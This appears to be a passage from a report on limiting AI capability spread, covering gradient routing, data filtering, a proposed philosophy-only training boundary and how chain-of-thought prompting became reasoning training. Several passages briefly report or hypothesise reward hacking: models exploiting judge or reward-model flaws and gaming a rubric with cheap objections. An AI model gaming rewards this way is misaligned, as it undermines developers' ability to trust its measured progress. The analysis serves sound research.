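A gradient indicates how the loss would change with each weight, and training uses it to decide how to adjust them all. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a method that blocks or scales gradients differently for different examples. In its simplest form:

**change in weight *i* = −learning rate × mask for weight *i* × gradient for weight *i***

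The mask determines whether an example updates a weight (1) or leaves it unchanged (0). A developer can therefore direct what the network learns about one subject into a reserved part, then delete that part.

Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed just 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "antibodies", to a small region in its first eight layers. After deleting the region, they briefly retrained the model on ordinary text and then on two passages about dangerous biology. Its loss on other such passages remained 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 for ordinary text. Leaving the routed words out of the loss calculation hardly changed the result, so the region had captured more than those words.

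The proposed explanation, called absorption, is that once the region has learned features useful for virology, those features also help the model predict unlabelled virology text. Training then puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn them.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) refined the method and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights. For articles labelled as other subjects, they set the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. Articles with uncertain labels updated all the weights. The method made learning other subjects about 6 per cent less efficient. The model needed 92 million tokens of training to recover its knowledge of biology, compared with 13 million for a model in which they had suppressed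 that knowledge by fine-tuning.

Developers can also keep the reserved part and restrict access to it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add modules that can be switched on or off for different users. The paper's announcement reports that one such model can approximate several models, each trained without one category of dangerous data, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Anthropic, which took part in the work, cautions that the tests measured next-word prediction rather than performance on real tasks, and that some capabilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate.

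These experiments on language models all targeted knowledge. Cloud and colleagues also trained an agent to walk to two kinds of square on a small grid, a diamond and a ghost, with a separate module for each. With labels for only 5 per cent of the squares, the diamond module did about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels. The modules separated the two goals, but each module still had to learn how to cross the grid, a skill both goals required. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) also applies the method to reinforcement learning, this time to target unwanted behaviour.

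### Filtering the training data

The simplest way to keep something out of a model is to remove it from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) searched documents for words associated with biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two such words, about 8 per cent of the pretraining data. A milder filter passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those it labelled harmless. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch.

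Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biological threats, with no measured loss in unrelated abilities. The models were substantially resistant to further training on the missing material, even over 300 million tokens. However, they could still use the dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering had removed facts but left the ability to understand and apply them.

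Filtering whole documents also removes harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used a classifier to find individual medical tokens, then either hid them from the model or excluded them from the loss. The largest model trained with the medical tokens hidden scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable decline in biology. An unfiltered model could match its medical performance with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth to match a model trained on document-filtered text.

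Anthropic has tried filtering information about weapons out of pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that this reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 per cent relative to chance while preserving beneficial capabilities.

For people who want models that are good at philosophy but lack dangerous knowledge, removing that knowledge may be more practical than confining an improvement to philosophy. Rathi and Radford's filtered models still predicted non-medical text well, and that text included philosophy articles. A company could therefore improve reasoning in general and leave out virology. This wouldn't satisfy critics who worry about AI R&D, which requires programming and reasoning, because developers can hardly filter out those abilities without damaging the model.

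### A boundary around philosophy

None of these experiments trained a model on philosophy, so any conclusion about philosophy is an inference from them. To confine an improvement to philosophy, a team would need one set of arguments on which the model should improve and another on which its behaviour should stay the same. Both sets should contain the same kinds of mistake, or the model could tell them apart without reasoning differently about them.

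One pair might begin with the objection to Newcomb's problem that no such predictor could exist. The second objection could be that governments never return all the revenue from a carbon tax, raised in a discussion that stipulates that this one does. Both objections deny a stipulation. The model would be trained to give the first an expert's low rating and the second whatever rating it gave before training, even if that rating was far too high.

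A team could find the most useful arguments for the second set with the method Kaczér and colleagues used to select benign examples. It would first train a copy of the model on philosophy without restrictions, then look for the policy arguments whose ratings changed most. The team would keep a third set, perhaps hypothetical legal cases, out of training to test whether the restriction also worked on unfamiliar material.

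The model would then be learning to reject a mistake in decision theory while still accepting it in tax policy. It might do this by recognising the topic, and conditional misalignment suggests that the cues could be superficial. If the model had learned to be strict whenever it saw the words "thought experiment", anyone could get its better judgement on a business plan by calling the plan a thought experiment, but ordinary tests on business plans wouldn't reveal that ability.

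Some arguments also belong on both sides of a boundary between philosophy and other conceptual reasoning. For example, whether a state may tax inheritance is a question of both policy and political philosophy. Supporters of selective improvement want models to get better at arguments about AI strategy too, so a boundary between conceptual reasoning and verifiable tasks would suit them better. It would also be easier to build, since mathematics and programming problems are easy to recognise.

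### Shared steps

Suppose a model uses the same internal steps to notice when someone denies a stipulation, whatever the subject. Removing the direction that represents these steps during training would prevent the gain in philosophy as well as in other subjects. Filtering wouldn't help, because people also deny stipulations in legal, scientific and everyday writing. Routing the philosophical training to a module would let a developer switch the gain off, but whenever the module was on, it could also improve arguments about policy. Absorption might strengthen this effect if the module were active while the model trained on other arguments. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that removing one capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it.

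An adapter like the one on the Qwen judge already offers this kind of control, because its owner can detach it. Being able to detach it limits who benefits from the training but doesn't narrow the skill. Knowledge of the philosophical literature would probably be easier to confine, since it resembles the knowledge that routing and filtering have removed.

Before training, a team could look for steps that philosophical and policy arguments share. Zhang and colleagues found the main directions in which a model's activations varied across the training prompts, then measured how much of its activation on each test prompt lay in those directions. When the overlap was greater, fine-tuning tended to shift the activations on training and test prompts more similarly. High overlap between philosophical and policy arguments would suggest that a gain in philosophical reasoning might spread to policy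 reasoning, although similar wording or format can also cause overlap.

A stronger test would train two copies of a model on the same philosophical objections and penalise one copy for changing its ratings of policy objections. If the penalised copy gained much less in philosophy, the two kinds of judgement would probably depend on shared steps. If it gained just as much, the steps might be separate, or the copy might have learned the wider skill but be using it only on prompts that look philosophical. Rewriting the policy objections to look like philosophy would help to distinguish these cases. If the penalised copy then judged them well, it had learned the wider skill.

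## The history of elicitation techniques that became training methods

Confining a gain to one model does not prevent method spillover, in which others adopt the method that produced the gain. The best-known case is chain-of-thought prompting, which began in 2022 as a way of writing prompts. By 2025, companies were training their strongest models to reason this way.

### From a prompt to a training loop

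Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added worked steps to the examples in prompts. In one example, the question is how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, while theirs gives the working first: Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. Both prompts end with a new question, how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. After the ordinary example the model answered 27, and after the worked example it wrote out the steps and answered 9.

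Wei and colleagues found that Google's PaLM solved 57 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the prompt included eight worked examples, up from 18 per cent with examples that gave only the answers. The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion weights, while smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. Wei and colleagues did no training. They warned that writing out reasoning by hand for fine-tuning could cost too much, and mentioned synthetic data as a possible solution.

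Two months later, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model write its own training data:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, then have it write reasoning and an answer for each question in a large set.
2. Keep the attempts that reach the right answer.
3. For each question it got wrong, reveal the answer as a hint and have the model reason towards it. Keep the successful attempts, but remove the hint.
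4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, then repeat the process with the new model.

The STaR experiments used GPT-J, which has six billion weights. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 37 per cent with worked examples in the prompt, 60 per cent after fine-tuning on the answers alone, and 72.5 per cent after STaR. A fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73 per cent. Wei and colleagues had found that prompting PaLM for reasoning barely helped on CommonsenseQA. Training may therefore bring out a benefit that prompting doesn't, although the two teams used different models.

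STaR builds on chain-of-thought prompting. Zelikman and colleagues cite Wei's paper and took their ten CommonsenseQA examples from it, with small changes to the reasoning. They also name expert iteration, a reinforcement learning technique, as an inspiration. Their loop approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The phrase "Let's think step by step" came after STaR, so STaR did not build on it. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, credited Wei's team and used the phrase to show that models could reason without worked examples. Adding it raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy on GSM8K from 10 to 41 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for eight worked examples. It didn't help on CommonsenseQA. Its main advantage was that it worked on many kinds of task, whereas somebody has to write suitable worked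 examples for each kind.

STaR's filter checks only the final answer, so it also keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 40 of 100 attempts and guesses in the other 60. If each question has five options, 12 of the guesses will be right, and 23 per cent of the reasoning that passes the filter will be bad. With two options, 30 guesses will be right, and 43 per cent will be bad. Zelikman and colleagues call filtering out bad reasoning in such cases an open problem. Their model sometimes just asserted that its chosen answer had the property the question asked for, without explaining why. A philosopher would criticise this reasoning, but it passes the filter whenever the answer is right.

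### Rewards for single steps

One remedy is to score each step of the reasoning. A process reward model learns to judge steps from labelled examples. In the version that *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) describes, the reward for a step is the estimated probability that it contains no error, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities:

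**score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ**

If four steps receive 0.98, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90, the solution scores only 0.25, even if its final answer is right.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) credits Uesato's team in 2022 and Lightman's in 2023 with showing that step-level reward models are more reliable than models that learn only from outcomes. Step-level rewards require a model to write out its steps, which researchers had already learned to elicit with chain-of-thought prompting. This suggests that chain-of-thought prompting influenced the work on step-level rewards, but doesn't establish that it did.

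Researchers then applied step rewards outside mathematics, where the influence is easier to document. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks biological protocols step by step, cites Lightman's work and mentions versions for science and medicine. *PRO-Step* (2026) also credits Lightman's team and extends the method to models that look up documents while they reason. In *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024), the steps are parts of a medical note. The reward model scored one step at 0.007 because it listed ibuprofen and a neck brace as treatments, which the model writing the note had invented.

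The spread has been slow, however. *PRO-Step* describes research on process reward models as still concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. *VersaPRM* (2025), which trains a reward model for several subjects, illustrates one difficulty with extending the method to philosophy. Its criteria require a good step to be correct, fit its context, head in a sensible direction, and be verifiable from common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference. A step that takes extensive effort to verify counts as bad. Much good philosophy would fail this test, since no quick reference settles whether an intuition about Newcomb's problem counts against a theory.

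*VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step rewards can learn to exploit the reward model's flaws without reasoning any better.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), large-scale reinforcement learning teaches the model "how to think productively using its chain of thought". The wording connects o1 to the earlier prompting work, but any influence from STaR or step rewards is an inference. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) traces a line from chain-of-thought prompting, through rewards for final answers and individual steps, to o1 and its rivals, but notes that only DeepSeek-R1 among these models has public implementation details. In *Learning to Reason, Insights from Language Modeling*, a talk from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, a speaker guesses what OpenAI scaled up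 but concedes that "nobody quite knows".

The Chinese company DeepSeek published much more about R1. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), credits both Wei's examples and Kojima's phrase with getting models to produce intermediate steps. DeepSeek rewarded an early version, R1-Zero, only for correct answers and the required format, and the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Like STaR, this training reinforces whatever reasoning reaches the right answer, but it also makes the reasoning in failed attempts less likely, instead of discarding those attempts as STaR does. The resemblance suggests that STaR influenced the method, though it could also have come from reinforcement learning more generally.

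According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of several research projects, DeepSeek tried process reward models, which reward individual reasoning steps, early in its work on R1 and abandoned them. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. It also concluded that using a model to supply these rewards would inevitably lead to reward hacking.

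By this time, training had made the original prompting technique redundant. DeepSeek advises users to describe a problem directly, because examples in the prompt consistently make R1 perform worse. The company also used R1's reasoning to train smaller models and released them, so these models benefited without going through the full training.

### How much one success shows

Chain of thought was a broad technique from the start, so this history gives only limited support to critics who expect a technique for philosophy to end up improving models in general. Wei's team first tested it on five sets of mathematics problems, five sets of common-sense tasks and two symbolic puzzles. In one common-sense task, models judged whether sentences about sport were plausible, and PaLM scored 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for an unaided sports enthusiast. The team suggested that the technique might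 in principle apply to any task that people can solve through language. A closer parallel would be a prompt that somebody developed for one subject and others later found useful in many.

Other researchers might soon have found chain of thought without Wei and colleagues. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) recounts that Nye's team had already had models write intermediate calculations on a "scratchpad", mainly when working with programs. The team had tried this both in prompts and in fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues credit Ling's team with pioneering written reasoning for mathematics problems in 2017, and Cobbe's team with extending that work in 2021. STaR's arithmetic experiments used Nye's format, so Zelikman and colleagues could have run that part of their study without Wei's prompt. The critics' argument depends on how much sooner a technique arrives because of a particular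 project, and Wei's project may have brought chain of thought forward by only months.

A fair comparison would start from a list of elicitation techniques that someone drew up without knowing which would succeed, such as every prompting method presented at one year's conferences. Researchers would then record four things about each technique:

- how narrow its original purpose was
- whether developers later built it into training
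- whether they credited it or arrived at the same idea independently
- how soon somebody else would probably have found it

The share of narrow techniques that spread would give a rough estimate of the risk from philosophical work. Chain of thought alone can't give that estimate, since people remember it because it spread.

Wei's paper describes three variants of chain-of-thought prompting that failed to match the original. Models wrote only an equation before answering, wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, or gave the reasoning after the answer. On GSM8K, the dots and the late reasoning did about as well as an ordinary prompt. The equation didn't help much on GSM8K either, but it did help on problems with one or two steps. The team designed these variants to find out why chain of thought worked, so their failure is poor evidence of how often promising techniques fail. The Counterexample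 Game would be a better entry on the list, because it is a philosophical method with obvious uses elsewhere and its early results were disappointing.

Chain of thought also became much more important once developers combined it with automatic checking. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and a program could score every attempt. A technique for philosophy would need another source of reward to spread in the same way.

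### Rubrics and judges in place of answer keys

Expert-rated arguments, rubrics and trained judges can supply such a reward. A rubric divides quality into separate criteria. A judge, usually another language model, scores an answer on each criterion, and a simple version of the reward is the weighted average:

**reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)**

Suppose a rubric for objections gives 40% of the weight to attacking a claim that the position depends on, 40% to giving a good reason against that claim, and 20% to brevity. The objection that Newcomb's predictor could not exist might score 0.2, 0.1 and 1.0 on these criteria, for a reward of 0.32. A longer objection that finds a real weakness might score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, for a reward of 0.70. Reinforcement learning would then make objections like the second more likely.

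The choice of formula affects what a model learns. Under this rubric, a short, irrelevant objection would still score 0.2 for brevity, so a model might learn to write many of them because that is easier than reasoning. LMCA's raters instead start from the product of centrality and strength, so an objection that fails on either one starts at zero.

Cooper and colleagues have used a rubric to grade arguments that models write. One model writes a new objection to a position in LMCA. A second model rates it, using the rating instructions and the existing objections to that position with their expert ratings. The team reports that the ratings are fairly accurate and hopes to add a measure of this skill to the Conceptual Reasoning Index. They present the procedure as a test, but a developer could use the same ratings as training rewards.

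Expert ratings can also be used to train the judge's reasoning. A judge could write out its reasoning about an objection, and training could keep the reasoning that ended close to the expert's rating. STaR similarly keeps reasoning that reaches the right answer, as *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes in its background section. With this method, experts would not have to write example reasoning for every objection, an obstacle that led the Qwen researchers to train a model to give single-digit ratings instead. As with STaR, however, training could keep bad reasoning, because a judge can reject a bad objection for a bad reason and still give the right rating.

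DeepSeek's report gives results from training a model on tasks without checkable answers. DeepSeek-V3 compared pairs of answers to questions that did not call for formal reasoning, judging each pair four times. DeepSeek used 66,000 of these pairs to train a reward model to score how helpful an answer was. The table shows R1's scores at successive stages. ArenaHard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers a model's answers to another model's.

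| Test | After initial fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning on reasoning | After further fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning with added preference rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised the AIME score by 15 points but lowered the ArenaHard score by about 4. The final stage raised ArenaHard by 17 points and AlpacaEval by 25, with much smaller gains in mathematics. This fits the view that skill at verifiable tasks can improve separately from other abilities, although DeepSeek had already done most of its mathematics training by the final stage, so there was less left to gain.

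The preference gains may also overstate how much better the answers became. Both tests use language models as judges, and DeepSeek created its training pairs with ArenaHard's prompt format, so R1 may partly have learned to write answers that such judges rate highly. A helpful answer also need not contain a good argument. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. It scored mathematics, programming and logic with rules rather than a reward model.

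For philosophical arguments, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a better judge but no results from training a writer against it.

### What philosophical work would add

Companies already train models on judges' scores, so philosophical work would add little to the basic method. The Qwen researchers compare their use of expert judgements to the established practice of training on human preferences. LMCA is also small by industry standards, with 2,140 ratings, whereas DeepSeek had 66,000 preference pairs and another 106,000 labelled examples just for safety.

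Philosophical work might teach companies more about getting good judgements on hard questions. A preference pair records only which answer the judge liked better. A company could instead have raters score criticisms of a research proposal separately for centrality and strength, as LMCA does for objections. The raters could also compare their judgements at length, as LMCA's raters did for seven to eight hours over about 50 objections. Because the Qwen judge used little data, companies may be more willing to pay for expert ratings in other fields.

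DeepSeek's report calls for new ways to define rewards for complex tasks that are hard to verify. Companies want such methods, so they will probably keep looking for them whatever philosophers do, and a philosophical project might produce a solution only slightly sooner. Companies would also quickly adopt a solution that worked, so the spillover depends on which problem a project solves. A way to stop writers from exploiting a judge would be useful wherever companies train models on judges' scores, while better ratings of objections to utilitarianism would mainly help philosophy.

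The announcement of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, describes the LMCA work as a collaboration with the company. Two of the six people who wrote it, Joe Benton and Ethan Perez, were at Anthropic, and the other four were at Redwood Research. The announcement presents the benchmarks as ways to measure models and does not mention training any model on LMCA. Claude Opus 5's lead on the index is not evidence of such training, since many other differences between models could explain it.

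Researchers elsewhere have to request access to the dataset and its ratings, but they can copy the method without access because the paper on LMCA includes the rating prompt. The Qwen researchers adapted this prompt for their judge.
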